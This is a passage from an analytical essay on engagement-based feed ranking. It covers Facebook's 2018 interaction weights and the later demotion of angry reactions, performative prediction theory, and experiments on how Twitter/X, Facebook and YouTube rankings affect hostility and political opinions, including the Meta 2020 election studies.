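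These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that campaigns negatively may prefer to blame Facebook. The accounts are still plausible because parties in several countries independently described a response that the points would reward. Other evidence is weaker. Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but the count began in autumn 2017, before the ranking change and during the Catalan independence crisis. In *Facebook Algorithm Changes May Have Amplified Local Republican Parties*, Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah examined the pages of more than a thousand local parties in the United States. Near the end of 2018, reactions to Republican posts rose well above those to Democratic posts, but only on Facebook. The researchers thought ranking changes might be the cause, but they could not observe the ranking itself, and the jump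 came months after the January launch.

### What staff proposed and what Facebook changed

In April 2019, a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of posts that reach people through long chains of reshares. Later proposals focused on "downstream MSI", which raised a post in someone's feed if the software predicted it would get more comments and shares as it passed along the chain. In early tests on political and health content, lowering this factor reduced the spread of false information. Facebook adopted the change for those two categories in spring 2020.

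Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, presented Zuckerberg with a plan to extend it. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Facebook took about three years to remove the extra weight it gave angry reactions. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook valued every emoji reaction at five times a like in 2017 and four times in 2018. In 2019, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Managers rejected proposals that year to value angry reactions less. In 2020,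 Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 times a like, and that September it cut the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to twice a like. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. Facebook adjusted other signals around the same time, so the change to the angry reaction may not explain all of the improvement.

The headlines about anger nevertheless exaggerate its share of the points. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that "love" had the same extra value and was far more common, with 11 billion clicks a week against 429 million. At five points each, love produced 55 billion points a week and anger about 2 billion, compared with 63 billion from likes. Angry reactions did their damage on the particular posts where they were concentrated. They were also ambiguous, just as a click can come from either interest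 or habit. Zuckerberg had publicly suggested that people use the angry reaction to show dislike, but the software responded by showing them more of the same.

Facebook also tried to demote harmful posts by halving their scores. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed.

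Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, responded to the Journal's series in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), accusing it of cherry-picking quotations and denying that the company ignored inconvenient research. He argued that some proposed fixes aren't worth the harm they do to other important aims. This is reasonable in general, but he didn't discuss the ranking weights or say which aims outweighed the proposals to change them. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesperson, told Hagey and Horwitz that the ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades.

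The claim that Stone rejected goes beyond what the documents support. The documents establish the point values, the warnings from staff and several decisions about fixes. They also offer good but indirect evidence that publishers and political parties changed what they posted. Zuckerberg's reasons come from another person's account of a meeting. The claim that the change made users themselves angrier or more divided remains an allegation. Testing it would require experiments like those that researchers ran around the 2020 US election.

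### Creators inside the loop

A company spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook ran three tests of the scale on a subset of users before launch. Such tests are good at detecting how users react to a different selection from the same supply of posts, but bad at detecting changes in that supply. A publisher that gets most of its traffic from people outside the test has little reason to rewrite its headlines until everyone gets the new ranking. The test therefore largely misses how creators respond, even if the engineers who run it expect them to.

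Facebook had given creators some consideration. In its experiments with extra likes and comments, it assumed ordinary users would write more if their friends responded, and Mosseri promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. But a provocative post about race can draw comments without asking for them. In De Pasquale and colleagues' example, ranking by relevance drove a creator away. BuzzFeed and the Polish party stayed and changed what they made, which is harder to notice because the number of creators remains the same.

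Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, said that any optimisation "gets exploited or taken advantage of". His account treats the publishers as a disturbance, although they were producing what the points rewarded.

### Stable and optimal predictions

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues developed a general mathematical model of loops like this in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

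Let *θ* stand for a model's parameters and *D*(*θ*) for the data that arise once people act on its predictions. Ordinary machine learning assumes the same data whichever model the company uses. Perdomo and colleagues instead judge each model by its average error on the data it brings about, which they call the performative risk:

PR(*θ*) = the average of *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) over cases *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*),

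where *ℓ* is the error on one case. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the available models. A performatively stable model has the lowest error on the data that it brought about itself, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

"Performative Prediction" gives an example of a biased coin that can be adapted to a feed with equal numbers of provocative and mild posts. Without the ranking's influence, 70 per cent of the provocative posts and 30 per cent of the mild ones attract a long comment. The model predicts a chance of 0.5 + *θ* for provocative posts and 0.5 − *θ* for mild ones. Because publishers and users respond to the ranking, the true chance rises by 0.2*θ* for provocative posts and falls by 0.2*θ* for mild ones.

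A model trained on the original data has *θ* = 0.2 and predicts 70 per cent for provocative posts. Once it is in use, the true figure becomes 74 per cent. Retraining raises the prediction to 74 per cent, and the true figure then moves to 74.8 per cent. With further retraining, both settle at 75 per cent, the stable point, where *θ* = 0.25.

The optimal model has *θ* = 1/3. It predicts 83.3 per cent for provocative posts, but the true figure is then only 76.7 per cent. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction makes the two kinds of post differ more, which makes each outcome easier to guess. A company that looked for the optimal model would be rewarded for making people more predictable.

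Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the error function has a suitable shape and the data change only mildly when the model changes. They also show that stable models are then close to optimal ones. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle, or it may settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable points arrive at the highest performative risk.

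The company cannot easily detect such a failure from its own records. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that a model is stable if it predicts well, in hindsight, on the data it induced, whereas judging whether it is optimal requires comparing it with another model on the data that other model would have produced. Facebook's logs after 2018 came from a feed that publishers were already writing for. A model that predicted comments well on those logs might look successful even if a different ranking would have led publishers to write something better.

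The theory fits Facebook imperfectly. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, but publishers took months to learn what the new ranking rewarded, so the same weights could lead to different posts in January and December. Both definitions also concern prediction error, and retraining changes the predictions but not the point values. The software could have predicted long comments perfectly while the 30 points for each one still favoured posts that started quarrels.

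### Goal, action, model and feedback

System safety engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a control problem. In *Engineering a Safer World*, which Dobbe (2022) quotes in a talk on AI safety, she describes safety as a property that arises from interactions among a system's components. Accidents result when nobody adequately enforces constraints on those interactions, so they can happen even when no part is broken. The 2018 case fits this description because the software raised comments as intended.

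*Engineering a Safer Recommender System* (Liu and Dean, 2022) uses four conditions for control, following Leveson and the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal that includes safety constraints as well as an objective, actions that affect the process, a model of how the process behaves, and feedback about its state. The paper applies these conditions to a recommender and its user. At Facebook, the managers who set the weights were a second controller above the software.

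| Condition | Ranking software | Facebook's managers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High predicted MSI | More interaction and daily use, with less harmful content as a competing aim |
| Action | The order of posts | Weights, demotions and decisions to launch |
| Process model | Predictions of each user's reactions | The belief that comments indicate worthwhile contact |
| Feedback | Likes, comments and reshares | Engagement figures, surveys, staff research and complaints |

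Liu and Dean attribute the failure to the process model, because the company did not anticipate that promoting posts with long comments would lead to anger and toxicity. They suggest that long comments may not have been associated with negative content when staff developed the metric, and that people's behaviour strengthened the link after launch. They treat creators' incentives as an additional dynamic, but the evidence from BuzzFeed and the parties shows that those incentives were central. A model of users alone would have missed creators' incentives even if it predicted every user's behaviour correctly.

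This diagnosis is convincing for January 2018 but doesn't explain the next two years. Feedback reached the managers fairly soon. Surveys in summer 2018 found that many users thought their feeds had got worse, Peretti wrote to the company that autumn, and the researchers' memos followed. The software counted comments without judging them, so it received none of this feedback, but the people in charge of it could have corrected it. The action condition failed in part, since halving a post's score achieved nothing when the score was a billion, but changing the weights worked where Facebook tried it.

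By April 2020, the main failure was in the goal. A safety constraint is a limit that the objective may not override. For example, a self-driving car must not hit another car to arrive sooner. Stepanov's memo describes the reverse, where the loss of MSI limited how far a safety measure could go. Liu and Dean observe that US law placed no constraints on how platforms curate content, so regulators had not set a safety constraint either.

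### Whether Facebook was in control

The focus on failed models may seem too generous to Facebook, which could change any weight whenever it liked. Immediately after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the company capped the weight on live video at 60 times the base value, down from a previous high of 600 times. Users could ask to see certain pages first, but nobody outside the company could change the weights, including the one on comments.

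The objection is right about the weights but less convincing about the results. Choosing a weight is like choosing the gain in the opinion model, where a small error about people can produce a large error in the outcome. Facebook's staff never fully worked out why engagement had fallen in 2017, and their fix lost its effect on visits within about a year. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had grown so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire.

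*Performative Power* (2022) defines a firm's performative power as its ability to cause change in a population of participants, and argues that competition and outside options reduce it. Publishers who felt they had to make bad content or lose their audience had few such options, which suggests that Facebook had great power over them. But a firm can have this power without knowing how participants will change.

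Responsibility does not require complete control. The lift operator needed authority, information, time and a model of the door. Facebook had the authority from the start. Its information and model were poor at launch, although a staff member had already warned that favouring "controversial" posts through emoji reactions might invite spam, abuse and clickbait. By the end of 2018, researchers had identified the incentive for publishers, and the company then had many months to act. There is therefore a much stronger case for blaming Facebook for keeping the weights than for choosing them. The parties that "use what works" share the blame for their own posts, but Facebook by then knew how they were responding and could make that response less rewarding.

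The problem of many hands is also smaller than usual here. Hundreds of people may have contributed to the ranking, but Stepanov's memo identifies who had the final say on extending the downstream fix. However, no one outside the company could demand an explanation at the time. Facebook did not publish its weights, and when the news site Mashable asked about emoji reactions in 2017, the company said they counted "a little more than likes", although they counted five times as much.

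## Experiments on the feed of Twitter and X

To test whether a ranking changes people, researchers must give comparable people different feeds, which outsiders could not easily do on Facebook. This was easier on Twitter, which became X in July 2023, because users could choose between a feed ranked by an algorithm and a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first from the accounts they follow. Researchers could compare the two without the company's help, and some later found a way to re-rank the feed themselves.

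Twitter's ranking algorithm resembled Facebook's points system. Twitter published part of its code in March 2023, and Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the weights in an accompanying file. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a commentary from a research centre at New York University, a retweet had a weight of 1, a like 0.5, a reply 27, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to 75. The software multiplied each weight by the predicted probability of that reaction and added the results. A tweet with a 10 per cent chance of a like, 1 per cent of a retweet and 0.1 per cent of a reply would score 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.027 = 0.087. A tweet with a 2 per cent chance of a like, 0.5 per cent of a retweet and 1 per cent of a reply would score 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.27 = 0.285. The second tweet would rank higher, although people are a fifth as likely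 to like it.

### What people engage with and what they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked users about the tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm selects. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed.

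Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the participant's political opponents or allies, and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side.

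The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings varied within the chronological feed. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility between political groups than those in the chronological feed. Readers felt 0.27 more anger, and their view of the opposing side was 0.17 worse. Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger rose to 0.75. The language model GPT-4 also rated the tweets, with similar results, so the findings don't depend only on how partisan readers interpret them.

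People wanted the tweets in the ranked feed only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. They wanted the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

This bears on whether a platform can work out a user's interests from engagement. The gap between engagement and interest differed between political and other tweets, so the ranking put some tweets above others that people wanted more. A gap of the same size for every tweet would not have affected the order. The evidence is indirect, because Milli and colleagues compared whole feeds rather than matching each person's clicks with their answers. Part of the gap may also come from Twitter's weights, which favoured replies much as Facebook's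 had favoured comments.

The researchers also simulated a feed based on the answers. They scored roughly 20 tweets per person, giving each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed. It also contained less political hostility, almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed, and tweets from the other side were rarer. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

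A survey may therefore measure what people want more accurately and still be a doubtful objective for a ranking. Milli and colleagues got a better result when they used hostility to break ties in score between tweets, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. The users' preferences did not include the aim of reducing hostility, so the designer had to add it.

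A pool of 20 tweets leaves little to choose from, and half of these came from the engagement ranking. A platform could search more widely for civil tweets from the other side that a user might welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The chronological feed used for comparison already contained some of the algorithm's influence, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them and authors learn to write what it rewards.

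### Turning the algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that suggests how large that influence may be. The participants were 4,965 active users in the United States, of whom 76 per cent had been using the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. This created four groups, two that kept their feed and two that changed it.

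| Feed before → during the experiment | Republican policy priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological → ranked | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Ranked → ranked | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Ranked → chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

The first column of results gives the average share of a person's chosen priorities that were issues Republicans tend to consider important, such as immigration and crime. The other two give the percentage of people who held the view named in the column. Turning the algorithm on moved all three figures in a conservative direction, to levels close to those of people who had used the ranked feed all along. Turning it off made no significant difference.

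Turning the algorithm on had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events. Turning it off had an effect of about 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. A small sample cannot explain this null result, because more people started on the ranked feed (3,759) than on the chronological one (1,206). Neither change affected party identification or affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one.

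Some participants installed an extension that let the researchers record the first 100 posts in each feed. In the ranked feed, conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common and liberal posts were 3 per cent more common. Posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common, while those from political activists were 27 per cent more common. The effects on opinion seem to come from Republicans and Independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, but the sample is too small to establish this firmly.

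These figures do not show that anyone at X intended the result. The experiment began more than six months after Elon Musk bought the company and about a year before he endorsed Donald Trump. Gauthier and colleagues note that earlier research had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content under its previous owners. A company that has read such findings can no longer call the effect unforeseeable, even if nobody chose it.

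### Why switching off may not undo the effect

In control engineering, a system has hysteresis when its response depends on its past as well as its present input. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees may turn the heater on at 19 and off at 21. At 20 degrees, the heater is then on if the room has been warming up and off if it has been cooling down.

On X, the effects of the ranked feed can persist through the list of accounts a person follows. Gauthier and colleagues obtained these lists for 2,387 participants. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who moved to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8 per cent of those who stayed. Most of the change involved conservative activists. People who turned the ranked feed off did not follow significantly different accounts from those who kept it on. The researchers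 also examined what participants would see in chronological order. After seven weeks on the ranked feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in this chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched.

Suppose a user follows 30 accounts that all post equally often, and activists run three of them. Activists then supply 10 per cent of the user's chronological feed. During seven weeks on the ranked feed, the user discovers and follows four more activists, who post as often as the others. When the user returns to the chronological feed, activists run seven of the 34 accounts and supply about 21 per cent of the posts. To get back to 10 per cent, the user must unfollow the four activists or follow 36 more accounts not run by activists.

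The opinion models that control theorists use for recommender design leave out the recommender's effect on whom people follow. In the model with Friedkin and Johnsen's stubborn users, the matrix *A* of people's influence on one another is fixed, so if the recommender is removed, opinions settle where they would have settled without it. On X, the recommender appears to have changed *A* by changing whom people follow. A controller designed for a fixed network would treat a change in opinion as temporary when it may last as long as the follow list does.

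Gauthier and colleagues did not turn the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, so hysteresis is an inference. The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default, and were somewhat older, more educated and heavier users of X. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but a trait they did not measure, such as a desire for control, could affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to a new one. Opinions might also persist because people remember what they read, regardless of whom they follow. A more direct test would return half of the newly exposed group to the chronological feed and survey everyone again months later.

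If the explanation is right, the choice of feed gives users less control than it seems to. Switching feeds changes how X selects and orders posts, but it doesn't change the list of accounts a user follows, which the algorithm helped to compile. X could restore everyone's list to an earlier date, but that would also remove accounts that people found through the algorithm and are glad to follow. A record of follows doesn't show which accounts a person would have chosen without the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may explain why replacing the ranked feed on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 did not change political attitudes.

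### Re-ranking the feed from the browser

Comparing the two feeds that X offers can't show the effect of a ranking that X doesn't offer. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built their own ranking for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

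The researchers wrote a desktop browser extension. When a participant opened the ranked feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server. A language model on the server checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. The server then returned the feed in a new order, which delayed the first load by about three seconds.

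The researchers recruited participants between 7 July and 14 August 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed the ten-day study. The first three days served as a baseline, when hostile posts made up 10.6 per cent of the posts people saw. For the next seven days, one experiment with 727 people tested the effect of moving hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91 per cent. A parallel experiment with 529 people tested the effect of adding hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed.

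Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But the confidence intervals are wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling, so either effect could be tiny. In short surveys within the feed, participants also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts and about 5 points more when they saw more, but the survey after the experiment showed no effect on emotions.

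This result need not conflict with the 2023 experiment, which found no effect on affective polarisation, because the two experiments changed different things. The extension removed nearly all the posts that its designers expected to cause hostility, while the choice between X's own feeds changed many kinds of content at once.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reshares when they made feeds more or less hostile. Engagement did generally rise with more hostile posts and fall with fewer, as a company worried about losing users' attention might expect. For example, the reshare rate rose from 0.52 to 1.07 per cent when they added hostile posts. The study was too small to establish whether such differences were real.

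Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. From September 2024 to February 2025, they used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, Reddit and X. They split 9,386 participants between a control group and five alternative rankings. One ranking promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and outrage. Others favored posts that both Republicans and Democrats would value, posts that contradicted political stereotypes, or reliable news.

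Across all five, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and on Reddit by 0.2. The platforms therefore seem to lose little attention, but participants reported slightly worse experiences on them, and there was no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. The polarisation effect was still present after months of treatment. Stray and colleagues did not report what happens after people remove the extension, so the feed may have to stay changed for people's feelings to stay changed.

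### Who can be the controller

A platform normally chooses both which posts to send and the order in which people see them. With the extension, X still chose the posts, but the researchers chose the order. In control terms, the extension was a second controller with a different objective, acting on the output of X's. It worked without X's permission because each user agreed to install it. Each user's consent gave the researchers authority over only that user's screen, and the researchers were accountable to that user and bound by research ethics rules.

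The researchers had much less control over the feed than X did. They could demote only posts that X had already delivered, and they had no access to its full stock of posts, so they took the hostile posts they added from other participants' feeds. Their browser extension did not reach people using the mobile app. At one of the two recruitment firms, 4,293 people started the screening but only 1,753 installed the extension, mostly because the others used unsupported devices or browsers. X could also change its website in a way that breaks such an extension.

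A bigger limitation is that these experiments, like Facebook's tests before its 2018 launch, were too small to show how creators would respond. Stray and colleagues expect larger reductions in polarisation if a platform adopted their rankings, partly because creators would then adapt. This is plausible but untested, and creators might also learn to imitate whatever the classifier labels as compassion.

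The experiments nevertheless make it harder for a platform to argue that detecting hostile posts in real time is impractical, because a university team did it from outside, with less information than the platform has and a three-second delay. A platform could still argue that it should not decide which political posts count as hostile. Piccardi and colleagues chose their eight features from earlier research on threats to democracy, and their participants agreed to take part, whereas most users of a platform would have no choice about its definition of hostility.

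### Small effects on YouTube

Experiments on YouTube recommendations give reason to doubt that a feed changes opinions quickly. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They manipulated recommendations to create "filter bubbles", where people mainly see content that agrees with them, and "rabbit holes", where recommendations lead to increasingly extreme content. Both had at most limited effects on opinions.

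University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* reports that participants watched videos on a custom-built interface for an average of 23 minutes before answering a survey. The median participant in the extension study by Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, spent about 19 minutes a day on X. At that rate, a participant in the seven-week 2023 experiment would have spent nearly 16 hours on the platform.

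The setting may matter as much as the length. Part of the effect on X seems to have lasted through people's new subscriptions, and a short session on a separate interface gives them little chance to build up a new list. The content also differed, as the YouTube experiments varied how well recommendations matched people's views and how extreme the recommendations became, while the extension targeted open hostility towards the other party.

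The findings are therefore compatible. Liu and colleagues provide strong evidence that an evening of recommendations does not turn a moderate into an extremist. They cannot rule out gradual change over months, though the effects on X after weeks of use were also small. A shift of 2 degrees out of 100 is modest, but a platform applies its ranking to millions of people at once, and even a small average shift could matter in a close election.

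Another argument against blaming the recommender is that people seek out extreme content themselves. Milli and colleagues note research that found users often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other websites, which suggests demand that the recommender did not create. But the results from X are a reason to ask how people came to subscribe. If a recommendation first introduced them to the channel, a later visit through the subscription would look like a free choice in the log, even though the recommender contributed to it.

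### X's ranking since the experiments

X has since replaced much of the system the researchers studied. On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish the new algorithm within seven days and to update the code every four weeks. X released it on 20 January. According to documentation quoted in PPC Land's trade report *X's algorithm source code drops*, X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", the rules of thumb its engineers used to write.

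X now predicts a user's reactions from their history of likes, replies, shares and other behaviour, using a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The transformer is based on Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. The newsletter *X just open sourced its algorithm* describes how the system, called Phoenix, retrieves a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from elsewhere on X, and then scores them. The objective is still predicted engagement, so the gap between what people engage with and what they want may well remain.

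xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the documentation for the published code, lists an update on 15 May 2026. It added a version of the ranking process that outsiders can run from retrieval to final scores, as well as components for advertising and for analysing the content of posts. But the release omits the weights, according to Glitchwire's *X open sources its algorithm again*, a technology site's summary, along with various thresholds and some components. In 2023, Allen could read in a file how many retweets a reply was worth. With the 2026 code, an outsider can see that X combines predictions of several reactions but cannot calculate how much a quarrelsome reply counts compared with a like.

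The feed's political effect depends on what the model has learned and on what people post, so even the complete weights would not be enough to determine it. The 2023 experiment measured the effect directly, but X has since rebuilt the ranking. Only a new experiment could show whether the conservative tilt found in 2023 applies to the present system.

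## The 2020 election studies and what outsiders can observe

An experiment on a ranking measures only the version running at the time. In 2020, Facebook (now Meta) changed its ranking repeatedly while a team of academics was measuring it.

The measurement was part of a joint project by Facebook's researchers and outside academics on how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. Facebook's researchers proposed it early in 2020. The public might not have trusted a study by company staff alone, and outsiders could not get the data to do one themselves. Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side, which had 17 members chosen without input from Meta.

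### How Meta and the academics divided the work

*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), one of the project's later papers, describes the arrangement. Meta paid for recruitment and surveys but paid the academics nothing. The two teams designed the studies together and registered their analysis plans in advance. Meta recruited most participants and recorded what they did on its platforms, while NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the questionnaires.

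Meta's staff also wrote the code that turned raw records into tables and did most of the initial analysis. The academics reviewed the code and looked at samples or totals over a shared screen. Where possible, they repeated the analysis on Meta's secure system, using data without identifying details. The lead academic authors had the final say over each paper. Meta could request changes only to protect confidential or personal information or to meet its legal obligations.

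The academics therefore controlled the content of the papers, but Meta held the records behind them. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described the academics as fully independent. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison whom the project had appointed to observe it, called the arrangement "independence by permission". *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes him as calling the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but also as finding that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

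When the first papers appeared, Wagner and several of the researchers told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had provided virtually all the data they requested, but the data it did not provide turned out to matter.

### Three months of chronological feeds

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when people lose the algorithmic ranking. In August 2020, adults in the United States saw invitations to take part at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the normal ranking. The researchers also surveyed participants about their politics up to five times.

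People who accept such invitations are unusual. In a parallel experiment that removed reshared posts, only 1.3 per cent of those who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and the control group spent 73 per cent more time on Facebook than the average US user. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble the wider population, which corrects for differences they could measure.

The chronological feed greatly changed what people saw, and they spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent of the feed, and posts from the other political side from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent. But after three months, the researchers found no significant difference in polarisation, political knowledge or participation.

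Iyer explains that Guess and colleagues thought three months might be too short, and that the participants' friends still had the ranked feed, which affected what those friends passed on. The changes in content may also have had opposing effects, since people in the chronological group saw fewer insults but more unreliable sources.

Meta interpreted the studies more simply in public. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* quotes Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, as writing that there was "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Some of the academics who produced the studies disagreed with how the company presented them.

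### Sixty-three emergency changes

Meta had prepared emergency measures for the election, which its staff called "break glass" measures. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the company made 63 such changes to the news feed during the experiment. Guess and colleagues had not reported them. The control group therefore did not see Meta's usual ranking for much of the study.

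Bagchi and colleagues used another Meta dataset, which records how often Facebook users viewed links to news. They sorted more than a thousand news outlets by their accuracy ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24 per cent lower than before. Ratings from another service, NewsGuard, gave similar results. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, so the emergency measures could account for a considerable part of the gap.

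To estimate roughly how much, suppose the chronological feed had 100 units of untrustworthy content, so that the ranked feed had 59.1. Suppose also that the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's amount by 24 per cent and did not affect the chronological feed. If they applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranking would have shown 59.1/0.76 = 77.8 units, or 22 per cent less than the chronological feed. If they applied only from 3 November, which covers 51 of the 91 days, it would have shown about 68, or 32 per cent less.

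On these assumptions, the ordinary ranking still did better than the chronological feed, but by less than the paper suggests. The assumptions favor the critics by attributing the whole fall to the measures, which may have caused only part of it. But they may also understate the measures' effect, since Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge in false election stories could have hidden some of it. The two papers also define "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues rate the outlet behind a link, while Guess and colleagues count sources with at least two reports of misinformation.

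*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the original authors stood by their process and results and said they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta did. Their paper had also acknowledged that a different ranking might have given different results. That caution is fair but general, and readers could not have learned from it that the ranking had changed halfway through.

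It is less clear whether the authors knew about the emergency measures. An article from the London School of Economics claims that they did not. But the Wall Street Journal had reported on the emergency plans in October 2020, and 12 of the paper's authors were Meta employees, according to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works. The academics may have known that the measures existed without knowing what each one did or when it applied.

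### What the dispute leaves standing

The project's later work supports the critics on the main point. González-Bailón and colleagues traced about a billion Facebook posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. Views of widely shared posts that fact-checkers had rated false fell from about 50 million a day in July to almost none just before the election. Views jumped the day after the election, fell again in late November and rose again in December, when Meta was withdrawing the measures. The researchers place the most intensive period of the measures between 9 October and 10 December, which covers nine of the experiment's 13 weeks.

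The academics among them asked Meta for more details of the measures but did not receive them, so they reconstructed a timeline from leaks and news reports. They suspect that Facebook made other important changes that nobody has documented. David Lazer, one of the lead authors, told Northeastern University that Facebook "pressed many buttons" and that nobody could say which one mattered. However, in 2023, Jack Bandy and Nicholas Diakopoulos studied one measure, which gave credible news sources more prominence, and found minimal effects.

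A leaked memo that Jackson helped to write for the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol describes 12 of the 63 changes. One of them demoted posts in proportion to the software's estimate of the probability that they were hateful or incited violence, so a post with a 30 per cent probability lost 30 per cent of its distribution. Facebook withdrew this change in early December and restored it after the attack on 6 January. On 30 November, it had stopped demoting posts with keywords about voter fraud. Meta gave the committee the full list with dates, but the committee never published it.

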